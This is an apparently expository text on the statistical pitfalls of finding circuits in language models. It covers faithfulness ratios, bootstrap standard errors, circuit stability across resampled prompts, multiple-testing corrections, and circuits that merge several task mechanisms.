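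On the same prompt, the circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. When Wu and colleagues added more edges, this rose to about 80, although it has to return to 0 once the circuit includes the whole model. They explain that a small circuit can match the model on a single prompt by chance while computing something different in general. Adding edges may bring the circuit closer to the model overall and still spoil that match. They therefore also score each circuit by the highest unfaithfulness found at its size or any larger size they tried.

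A small error can produce a score of 80 if the total effect is tiny. Wu and colleagues checked for this pattern and found that prompts with small total effects tended to have high unfaithfulness, even though the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

They trace the pattern to the most important edges, which contribute much more when the total effect is larger, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. Suppose the circuit's edges contribute 8 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the omitted edges contribute 2 on both. The circuit then recovers 80% of the total effect on the first prompt and 33% on the second, although it falls short by 2 on both.

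Faithfulness scores can be far more extreme when the circuit and the omitted edges contribute with opposite signs. If the circuit contributes 1 and the omitted edges contribute −0.99, the total effect is 0.01 and faithfulness is 100. Wu and colleagues would treat such a score mostly as an artefact of dividing by a small total. That is reasonable for predicting the size of the metric across a dataset. But explaining why the model barely responds to the changed word on this prompt requires the omitted edges, because they cancel almost all of the circuit's contribution.

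Small total effects also occur on prompts that analysts have reason to care about. In subject-verb agreement, the metric should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on its partner. A small total effect means that the two values are nearly equal, so the model either has almost no preference on both prompts or gets at least one wrong. In the first case, a modest gap between circuit and model can reverse the answer. In the second, the prompt pair contains one of the model errors that circuits have so far reproduced badly. Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for whole datasets because it is lenient towards such prompts, but this leniency makes it unsuitable for studying errors.

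The reply is more convincing about the outliers than about the rest of the distribution. A few tiny denominators can explain scores of tens of thousands of per cent, but Miller and colleagues also report a spread of up to 50 points across the middle half of the prompts. Uneven contributions may account for some of this spread, but Wu and colleagues did not show how much, because they tested circuits from their own search method rather than the hand-made IOI circuit.

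Miller and colleagues also studied a circuit in a small four-layer model that completes the descriptions of variables in Python code. The probability this circuit gives to the right answer varies widely between prompts. Near-zero denominators cannot cause this variation, because the measure involves no division. Some of it may come from the full model, which need not be equally confident on every prompt, so comparing the circuit with the full model on each prompt would be stronger evidence.

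The correlations cover only three tasks in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and many are not statistically significant at particular circuit sizes. Wu and colleagues attribute the non-significant results to templates on which every prompt has low unfaithfulness, which leaves little variation to explain. On the year-completion task, the plain difference rose with the total effect and then fell, so they removed the top 30% of the range of total effects before computing that correlation for each template.

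One of their examples shows that a poor match on a single prompt can be a real failure. They took the circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability and that prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. The two prompts come from different templates, so the example is weak evidence about variation within one template, but the result is a failure whatever the denominator.

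Extreme scores can also occur over whole datasets. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a Pythia-70M circuit on a dataset of ambiguous sentences, meaning that the circuit's logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. A researcher could not tell from that figure alone whether the circuit overshot the full model by a large amount or the total effect was small.

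Analysts can avoid much of this dispute by plotting the circuit's metric against the full model's, with one point per prompt. Points far from the diagonal represent prompts with large errors, whatever the ratio of the two metrics. If the metrics have opposite signs, the circuit prefers a different answer from the model on that prompt. Miller and colleagues' worst case is then the prompt with the largest gap between the metrics, which is usually more informative than the prompt with the smallest denominator in the ratio.

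## Estimating the sampling error of an average

If an analyst computes a component's exact effect on each of 100 prompts, the average effect over those prompts is also exact. But it is only an estimate of the average over a wider population of prompts, because another 100 prompts would have given a different average. This sampling error is the only statistical error when the outcome metric is deterministic and the patches are run rather than approximated.

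### The term that a trial cannot estimate

The result of a randomised trial also depends on which patients happened to get which drug. Neyman derived how much the estimated average effect varies over all the ways the coin tosses could fall. For N patients, of whom n₁ get the new drug and n₀ the old one, the variance is

V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀ − V(effect)/N.

V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the outcomes on each drug, and V(effect) is the variance of the individual effects. Researchers can estimate V₁ and V₀ from the trial's data, but not V(effect), because nobody can observe an individual effect. They therefore usually drop the last term and accept a variance estimate that may be too large.

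In the blood pressure example, V₁ is 125 and V₀ is 25. With 100 patients on each drug, the first two terms add up to 1.5. The last term, which is subtracted, is 0.75 if the drug harms a quarter of patients and 0.25 under the pairing in which it harms nobody. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is 0.87 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. Researchers who cannot tell which case holds leave out the last term and report 1.22.

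That figure is correct if the 200 patients are a random sample and the question is about the population they came from. Sampling the patients then adds V(effect)/N to the variance, which cancels the last term. An analyst with 200 prompts and the same outcomes has only this added error, with a variance of 0.75 or 0.25. The analyst can calculate it from the list of effects, but V(effect) is missing from the trial.

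### The standard error

If n prompts are independent draws and their effects have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average is s/√n. About 95% of samples give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the population average. For an average of 0.4 on 100 prompts:

| Standard deviation of effects | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

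With a standard deviation of 0.6, the analyst would need 900 prompts to get the narrower interval.

The formula can fail badly when a few prompts have large effects. The head described earlier, for example, has an effect of −3 on the 1% of prompts the model gets wrong and no effect on the rest. About 37% of samples of 100 prompts contain none of those prompts, so they give an average and a standard error of 0.

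To compare two heads, the analyst should subtract their effects on each prompt before computing the standard error. Suppose their average effects are 0.40 and 0.35, both standard deviations are 0.6, and the effects have a correlation of 0.9 across 100 prompts. The difference of 0.05 then has a standard error of 0.027. Treating the two sets of effects as separate samples would give 0.085.

### Prompts that share a template

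Prompts from one template are not independent. If a template makes a head's effect unusually large, it tends to do so whatever word fills the slot, so each further prompt from that template adds little information.

The within-template correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in effects that lies between templates. T templates with m prompts each carry the information of

Tm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

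independent prompts. Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions. If ρ were 0.3, a figure assumed here for illustration, the denominator would be 51.4, and the 2,873 prompts would be worth about 56 independent ones. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.080, seven times the 0.011 that s/√n gives.

More professions would hardly help. Even an unlimited number would raise the 56 only to 57, whereas each new template adds about 3.

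When every template has the same number of prompts, the analyst can simply treat the 17 template averages as the data and divide their standard deviation by √17. Resampling by template is more flexible, because it also works for medians and faithfulness scores. It is a form of the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new datasets from the original one. The steps are:

1. Draw 17 templates at random from the 17, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
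2. Take all the prompts from each template drawn, as many times as it was drawn, and compute the average.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting averages estimates the standard error.

Resampling individual prompts would bring back the misleading 0.011.

With three templates, this bootstrap gives a standard error about 18% lower than the one computed from the template averages, and with one template it gives 0. Wu and colleagues' year-completion prompts all follow one template, so they can't show how the averages would change with other templates. Their IOI prompts follow 14 templates, and their subject-verb agreement prompts follow 30.

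What to resample depends on the claim. If the claim covers any profession but only these 17 sentence frames, the analyst should resample the 169 professions and keep all 17 prompts for each. If it covers new professions and new frames, both contribute sampling error. Because people write the frames rather than drawing them at random, an interval for new frames also relies on the assumption that they resemble the old ones.

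### From averages to circuits

A circuit search uses averages to decide which edges to include, so a small sampling error can change the circuit. Suppose there is room for only one of two edges, their population averages are 0.40 and 0.38, and the difference between their sample averages has the same standard error as before, 0.027. The search will choose the wrong edge in about 23% of samples, even though neither sample average is far from its population value.

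Méloux and colleagues' search can magnify the error further. It starts with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores and adds more, up to 2,000, until some path connects the input to the output. If one edge on that path scores just below the cutoff, the search may have to add several others.

Méloux and colleagues measured the stability of EAP-IG circuits on three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and year completion) in three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version). They resampled the prompts to create bootstrap datasets, used each one to find a circuit, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They repeated this with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

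| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index, as reported | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean Jaccard index, same five cases | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mean circuit error, as reported | 0.440 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Mean circuit error, same five cases | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The reported means cover eight combinations of model and task for the bootstrap and the new datasets, but only five for paraphrases, because the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five shared combinations, new datasets and paraphrases give nearly the same circuit error, so most of the reported gap between 0.300 and 0.150 comes from leaving out a task with high error. The bootstrap still gives much less stable circuits. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small also raises the bootstrap's average Jaccard index, because the search finds the same single-edge circuit every time,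 which gives an index of 1.

### Why the bootstrap figure is lowest

The repeated prompts are an obvious possible explanation. On average, a bootstrap dataset contains about 63% of the original prompts, some more than once, and provides roughly as much information about the wider population as a new dataset half its size.

But repeated prompts should not make bootstrap circuits less similar to one another, because any two bootstrap datasets also share many prompts, which offsets the effect of the repeats. The difference between two bootstrap averages varies about as much as the difference between averages from two new datasets of the original size. With 100 independent prompts and a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.085 in both cases.

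Méloux and colleagues interpret the low figure as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample of prompts. Such sensitivity cannot explain the gap, because new datasets are also samples of prompts.

A more likely explanation is that the experiments used different prompts. For IOI and year completion, the existing dataset came from one earlier study and the prompt generator from another. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, bootstrap circuits disagree with the full model on 69% of prompts, the same rate as the circuit from the original dataset, while circuits from new datasets disagree on only 22%. Resampling the same prompts would not produce such a difference. On subject-verb agreement, where a single generator supplied the prompts, the Jaccard indices are closer. In the two Llama models, they are 0.66 and 0.69 for the bootstrap and 0.80 and 0.77 for new datasets.

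The number of prompts may also have differed, which would matter because larger datasets produce more stable circuits. The paper does not give dataset sizes. A researcher could settle the question by generating several datasets of equal size, bootstrapping one of them, and comparing the overlap between circuits from different datasets with the overlap between circuits from bootstrap resamples. Until then, 0.561 is a weak estimate of how much circuits vary through sampling alone.

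In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices cluster around several values. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the search may settle on several distinct but stable circuits for the same task. The clusters could also come from a near-tie between two edges or two paths, which would make the search alternate between a few versions of one circuit.

### How stable is stable enough?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling. A fixed minimum for that index would be hard to justify. With a minimum of 0.8, for example, only the single-edge circuit would pass under the bootstrap, but four of the eight cases would pass with new datasets.

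The same pass mark would also be stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a circuit of 7 lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75, which would fail. A circuit of 826 edges could have 91 replaced and still pass. The index doesn't measure the importance of edges either, and a replaced edge may have had almost no effect on the answer.

Reporting how often the search selects each edge is more informative than reporting one index for the whole circuit. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small while varying the data and the search settings together. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of circuits, and only 7 in more than 80%. A reader can have more confidence in those 7 edges than in any single circuit.

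*CIRCUS* (2026) applies this idea by scoring each edge by the share of pruning settings under which it stays in the circuit. It holds the prompt fixed, so a score of 1 means that the edge survives every setting tried on that prompt. The score does not measure whether the edge would survive on other prompts. *CIRCUS* also notes that the score carries no formal guarantee about how many retained edges are false discoveries.

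Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use the bootstrap to discard edges whose scores do not have a consistent sign. They compute each edge's score in τ bootstrap datasets and keep the edge if the interval

mean ± z × (standard deviation of the τ scores)/√τ

lies entirely beyond a threshold. The division by √τ is a mistake if the interval is meant to show sampling error. The standard deviation of bootstrap averages is already the standard error, while τ is just the number of times the computer repeated the exercise. Suppose an edge has a mean score of 0.05 and a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.06. The proper 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so the sign is uncertain. With 100 resamples, the formula gives 0.04 to 0.06, and more resamples would narrow the interval further without a single new prompt. The filter may still help a search in practice,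 but passing it is weak evidence that an edge's sign would hold in another sample.

### Scoring edges by conductance

Part of the instability comes from the approximation that produces the scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient over its K steps by the total change in an edge's activation. This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation changed much more during some steps than others.

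The variant that Wu and colleagues used to find a circuit for each prompt, called conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), instead weights each gradient by the change in activation during its own step:

- EAP-IG: (total change in activation / K) × sum of the gradients
- CEAP: sum of (gradient at each step × change in activation during that step)

They illustrate the difference with a metric that is the sum of two branches. Over three equal steps, the activation in branch 1 rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The branch therefore contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. Branch 2 rises by 1 in each step with a gradient of 1/3, and contributes 1. CEAP gives exactly these values. EAP-IG gives branch 1 a score of (5/3)/3 × 2 = 1.11 and branch 2 a score of 1, which reverses their order. (The paper's proof prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, but the order is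 the same.)

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches in the same order as exact patching when the metric is a sum of separate branches. The proof does not extend to networks in which the branches interact.

They tested the method on the same three tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement, searched for a circuit using each, and compared all six pairs at every circuit size. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

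A method could score perfectly on this test by choosing the same irrelevant edges every time, so Wu and colleagues also measured unfaithfulness. CEAP's clear gain is in repeatability, since its circuits matched the models well but not consistently better than EAP-IG's. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached low unfaithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all subject-verb templates, but the results on IOI and year completion were inconclusive.

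That gain applies to new words in familiar templates. Wu and colleagues ran the comparison separately for each template because they believe different templates activate different circuits, so the test leaves out the error from the choice of templates. Four subsamples is also a small number, and the six overlaps are not independent because each circuit appears in three of them.

### Testing many components at once

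Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level would produce about 7 false positives on average if no head had any effect. Testing the model's 32,491 edges would produce about 1,600.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. To count as significant, a head's average then has to be at least about 3.6 standard errors from zero, and an edge's average at least about 4.8. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

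The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and reports that result and all those before it. With p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results are reported. Bonferroni would keep only the first two. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied the procedure to tests of whether groups of neurons were more important or coherent than random groups, which lowered the cut-off for significance from 0.05 to 0.025. The paper notes that the procedure relies on independent tests. Tests of heads patched on the same prompts are not independent, although the guarantee also holds under some forms of positive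 dependence.

Neither correction removes the bias from selecting the components with the highest observed averages. If all 144 heads had a population average of 0.4 and independent errors with a standard error of 0.06, the highest observed average would typically be about 0.56. Selecting components on one set of prompts and estimating their effects on another avoids this bias, as it does for patterns found after the fact. Méloux and colleagues find and evaluate each circuit on the same data, a common practice that tends to make circuits look better than they are.

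A test against zero also becomes less useful as the number of prompts grows. Almost every component of a network changes the output slightly, so with enough prompts nearly all of these effects become statistically significant. A more informative test compares an effect with the smallest size that matters, or with the effects of comparable components.

### Random heads and random networks

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares patching its circuit's heads with two controls. The first patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. The second patches the circuit's heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. The paper attributes a restored answer to the circuit only if patching the circuit restores it better than both controls do.

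The comparison with random heads controls for the number of heads and their positions, but it favours the circuit. The random heads come from those that had already failed a significance test, so they are likely to have small effects. Drawing them from all heads would be a harder test of whether the circuit is special.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a comparison with whole networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

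The analyst applies the same interpretability method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and scores each explanation. The p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 20 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies.

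With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which leaves no room to correct for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would need at least 2,879 random networks. The paper calls beating a random network a very low bar.

How easily a trained network can outscore an untrained one in mediation analysis depends on the score. In Vig and colleagues' experiments, the mean total effect was nearly a thousand times larger in trained GPT-2 small than in the untrained version, so almost any sizeable effect in the trained model would exceed those in the untrained one. Faithfulness is a harder test because it is divided by the network's own total effect, so a circuit in a random network can score close to 1 by reproducing a behaviour that the network barely shows.

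## Testing whether one average combines several mechanisms

More prompts reduce the sampling error of an average, but they don't help if the average covers two different ways of producing the answer. Suppose a model relies on attention head 1 for half of its prompts and on head 2 for the other half, and the head it relies on always supplies the whole logit difference of 4:

| Prompts | Effect of head 1 | Effect of head 2 |
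|---|---|---|
| First half | 4 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |

If an analyst keeps every head with a mean effect of at least 0.5, the circuit includes both heads. It matches the model on every prompt because it always contains the head that the prompt requires. But the two heads never cooperate, so an analyst who then tries to work out how they do is starting from a false assumption.

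In another model, both heads might contribute 2 on every prompt. The means, the circuit and its faithfulness would be the same as in the first model, where each head has an effect of 4 on exactly the prompts where the other has none. Only the effects on individual prompts would differ.

A rarely used mechanism can disappear from the circuit. Suppose 5% of the prompts depend on a third head, again with an effect of 4, and the rest are split evenly between heads 1 and 2. The mean effects are then 1.9, 1.9 and 0.2, so head 3 falls below the threshold. The circuit still recovers 95% of the dataset's total effect, but it recovers nothing on the prompts that depend on head 3. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would restore head 3, but it would also include every head that has a negligible effect of 0.2 on each prompt.

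### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuit searches in real models combine mechanisms in this way. Their four tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with an incomplete sentence about one box. If the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, for example, the model has to complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". In sequence completion, the model has to continue a repeating list of names.

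For each pair of tasks, the team searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from one task, on 600 from the other, and on 600 drawn equally from both. They scored edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%, which in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is roughly 50,000 of a million edges. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. The results for addition and entity binding in the Llama model were:

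| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. A reader who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect that it covers two unrelated tasks.

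Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search therefore built the mixed circuit almost entirely from parts of the other two, rather than finding a third mechanism that serves both tasks.

All three circuits have the same number of edges, so these shares also show how much of each single-task circuit survived, which was 83% for entity binding but only 43% for addition. Since faithfulness on addition stayed at 0.92, more than half of the addition circuit's edges were probably unnecessary for that score. A budget of 5% is evidently enough for both tasks, but with a much smaller budget, the search might have had to sacrifice one of them.

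The pattern was similar in the other models. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. The gradient approximation doesn't explain the pattern either. Rai and colleagues also patched every edge directly in GPT-2 small, using 200 prompts per circuit. The IOI circuit scored 0.14 on sequence completion and the sequence circuit scored −0.15 on IOI, but the mixed circuit scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

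When the team scored edges with plain attribution patching, mixing occurred in seven of nine combinations. One exception was addition and entity binding in the Llama model, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Testing that circuit on each task separately would reveal the failure. The same check would not reveal the mixture in the table above, because both scores there are high.

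The team also varied the proportions of the two tasks in steps of 10 percentage points. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's faithfulness once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, and matched the dedicated circuit's faithfulness at 40%. The smallest share they tried was 10%, so they did not test what happens to a mechanism that serves only 5% of the prompts.

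### Moving circuits between variants of one task

Even a dataset for a single task could combine several mechanisms if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues looked for such differences by writing 32 variants of their four tasks. Some variants changed the difficulty, for example by naming three people instead of two in an IOI prompt. Others changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, or the vocabulary, for example by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y".

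They compared only variants of the same task that differ in one such respect. For each pair, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. Write f(C, D) for the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. The shortfall when the circuit for variant i moves to variant j is

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

Both terms use the same test prompts, so the shortfall compares the borrowed circuit with the one found for those prompts. If variant j's own circuit scores 0.9 and the borrowed one scores 0.6, the shortfall is 0.3.

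A small shortfall could be due to chance, so the team set a noise floor for each variant:

1. Take a bootstrap sample of the variant's 200 test prompts and compute the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on it.
2. Do the same with a second, independent sample, and record the absolute difference between the two scores.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the difference that 95% of the repetitions do not exceed.

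A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the higher of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9. The team left out one pair whose floor was about 122 points because the model's total effect on one of the variants was nearly zero.

This left 136 pairs, counting each model separately:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
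|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32%) transfer in both directions. This percentage mostly reflects one task, entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Giving each task equal weight raises it to about 50%.

The counts also give small and large failures equal weight. Two of the addition pairs fail in one direction, although no shortfall in that task exceeds about 0.03. Rai and colleagues found a much larger failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using lists of eight objects and varying which object the question asks about. The circuit for questions about the first object scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth object's own circuit scores 0.93.

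### What a one-way transfer can mean

When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one prompt variant may require all the components the other does, plus more. In the Llama model, the circuit for IOI prompts with three people scores 0.98 on two-person prompts, compared with 0.90 for the two-person circuit itself. The two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on three-person prompts, which are harder and so plausibly require extra components. Rai and colleagues also mention the possibility that the two variants rely on distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

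A one-way transfer may also occur because the search found a poor circuit for one variant. On entity-binding prompts with three objects, the Qwen model's three-object circuit scores 0.41, half of what the two-object circuit scores on the same prompts. If such a circuit fails elsewhere, that is weak evidence about how the model works.

The test also misses scores that are too high, because it counts only low scores as shortfalls. The Qwen circuit for lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the two-object circuit scores 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the eight-object circuit produces almost twice the model's effect. Some of the 43 pairs that transfer both ways may therefore match the model less well than a successful transfer would imply.

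The noise floor accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuits. Rai and colleagues report that circuits found on separate halves of the same variant have a Jaccard index of 0.58, so even searches on similar prompts select many different edges, and this instability may cause some of the shortfalls. In another respect, the floor may be too high because it compares scores on two independent draws of prompts. The two circuits in a shortfall are tested on the same prompts, so some of the random variation cancels. An analyst could avoid both problems by testing circuits from separate halves of one variant on the same new prompts and using the gap between their scores as the floor.

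In seven pairs of prompt variants, the circuits transfer in neither direction. These pairs are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, since neither circuit can contain everything the other variant needs. Four are IOI pairs. In all three models, circuits for prompts with names fail on prompts with letter labels, and vice versa. In the Llama model, the same is true of three-person prompts and prompts with an added filler sentence. The other three pairs each compare entity-binding questions about the eighth object with questions about an earlier one.

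Even these failures vary widely in size. In the Llama model, the circuit for the first object loses 39 points on questions about the eighth, and the circuit for the eighth loses 18 on questions about the first. In the Qwen model, the circuit for the eighth object loses only 5.9 points on questions about the fourth, close to the lowest floor for this task and model, which is 5.5. The Llama circuits for names and letter labels each recover 78–79% of the model's behaviour on the other's prompts, compared with 90–92% for the circuit that belongs to those prompts. These two variants probably share most, but not all, of a mechanism.

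Edge overlap poorly predicts these outcomes. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transfer in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both directions. All three are close to the 0.58 for two halves of the same variant and far above the 0.026 expected for two random sets of the same size.

### Grouping prompts by their edge scores

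The transfer test requires the analyst to guess in advance which feature of the prompts matters. Rai and colleagues also tried to find groups of prompts without using such labels. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every edge on each prompt. Each prompt then has a list of scores, with about 32,000 entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for the Llama model.
2. Rank each prompt's edges by the absolute value of their scores, and mark with a 1 the smallest set of top edges that accounts for 99% of the total. Mark the rest with a 0. If four edges have scores of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first three get a 1.
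3. Reduce each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of edges that vary most between prompts.
4. Divide the prompts into K groups with k-means clustering. This method places K centres among the prompts, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
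5. Search for a circuit in each group separately.

The second step discards the sign of each score, so it can't distinguish prompts where a component helps from prompts where it hurts by the same amount. The team reports similar results without this step, but an analyst who suspects that a component has both effects should keep the signs.

Splitting a dataset in any way produces circuits that differ somewhat, so the team also split the prompts at random into the same number of groups, with matching sizes. The groups based on edge scores are informative only if their circuits differ more systematically than those from the random groups. For example, one group's circuit might work on prompts with names and fail on prompts with letter labels, while another's does the reverse.

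The procedure separated mixtures of different tasks well, and in all three models every group contained prompts from a single task. GPT-2 small's mixture had only two tasks, IOI and sequence completion. The procedure split the IOI prompts into four groups and the sequence completion prompts into three. Circuits from the IOI groups scored near zero on sequence completion, and vice versa, while circuits from random groups worked on both tasks. The seven groups don't necessarily correspond to seven mechanisms, though. Two of the IOI groups consisted of prompts with letter labels, but only one of their circuits worked best on such prompts.

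Separating variants within a task was harder. The team used a statistical rule to choose K for the mixtures of tasks, but within a task this rule gave far too many groups, typically ten when there were two or three variants, so they set K to the true number of variants. The within-task results therefore show what the procedure can recover when the analyst already knows the number of groups, which is seldom the case in practice.

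On the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction, the procedure mostly put the two variants in different groups. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In four of the seven cases, some circuits clearly worked on one variant and some on the other. A fifth case showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven.

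On the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method therefore confirms the clearest differences but doesn't reliably detect subtler ones. The margin of five cases to two is also small.

A clean separation of prompts does not by itself show that they need different circuits. In the Llama model, the procedure perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, but the circuits found for the two groups performed equally well. Both circuits scored 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. The lists of edge scores may have differed only because the prompts have different lengths. For this reason, Rai and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses and test the circuits on new prompts.

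### A circuit for every prompt

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt instead of grouping prompts. They took 1,000 prompts from each of three tasks (subject-verb agreement, IOI and year completion), scored the edges in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M with CEAP, and compared the circuits for every pair of prompts. They usually made the circuits just large enough for the average unfaithfulness to fall below 0.2, but on IOI in GPT-2 small, even 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, were not enough.

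The circuits clustered by template. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two distinct groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models use different circuits for different templates on all three tasks, but their year-completion prompts all follow a single template, so the results can't support that conclusion for year completion.

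The earlier prompts about senators and teachers, where one prompt's circuit favoured the wrong verb form on the other, show the overlap more precisely. Their circuits contain 712 and 754 edges, and their reported Jaccard index of 0.126 implies that they share about 164. That is less than a quarter of either circuit, but ten times as many edges as two random sets of these sizes would share.

Wu and colleagues argue that since people can phrase a task in countless ways, it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers the whole task. This would follow if each new template activated a new circuit. But in GPT-2 small, the 30 agreement templates formed only two broad groups. If further templates mostly fell into these groups, a few circuits might cover nearly all of them. Whether they would is unknown, because the experiment didn't test a later batch of templates to see how many needed their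 own circuit.

They also tested whether sparse training makes a model reuse one circuit. Most weights in a sparse model are zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. They compared a sparse and a dense model with similar performance on Python code, using circuits with about 5.2% of the edges. On a task that requires the right closing quotation mark, the average overlap (Jaccard index) between circuits for prompts from different templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one. On a task that contrasts "else" with "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Sparsity therefore did not make the model reuse one circuit. Among sparse models, overlap between templates increased as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may only mean that fewer connections have to serve more purposes.

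### Why averaged circuits can agree when single prompts do not

Wu and colleagues present their findings as an explanation for large changes in circuits under paraphrasing, citing Méloux and colleagues. But the average Jaccard index in the cited experiment was high, at about 0.8. The same model can have high overlap between circuits found on paraphrased datasets and almost no overlap between circuits found on single prompts.

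Suppose a model uses edges 1–10 for one group of templates and edges 11–20 for another, with an effect of 2 for each edge in use. Circuits for single prompts from different groups then share no edges. Now suppose two datasets use different words and sentences, but each draws half its prompts from each group. Every edge then has a mean effect of 1 in both datasets. A circuit search with a threshold of 0.5 returns all 20 edges for each dataset, so the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 1.

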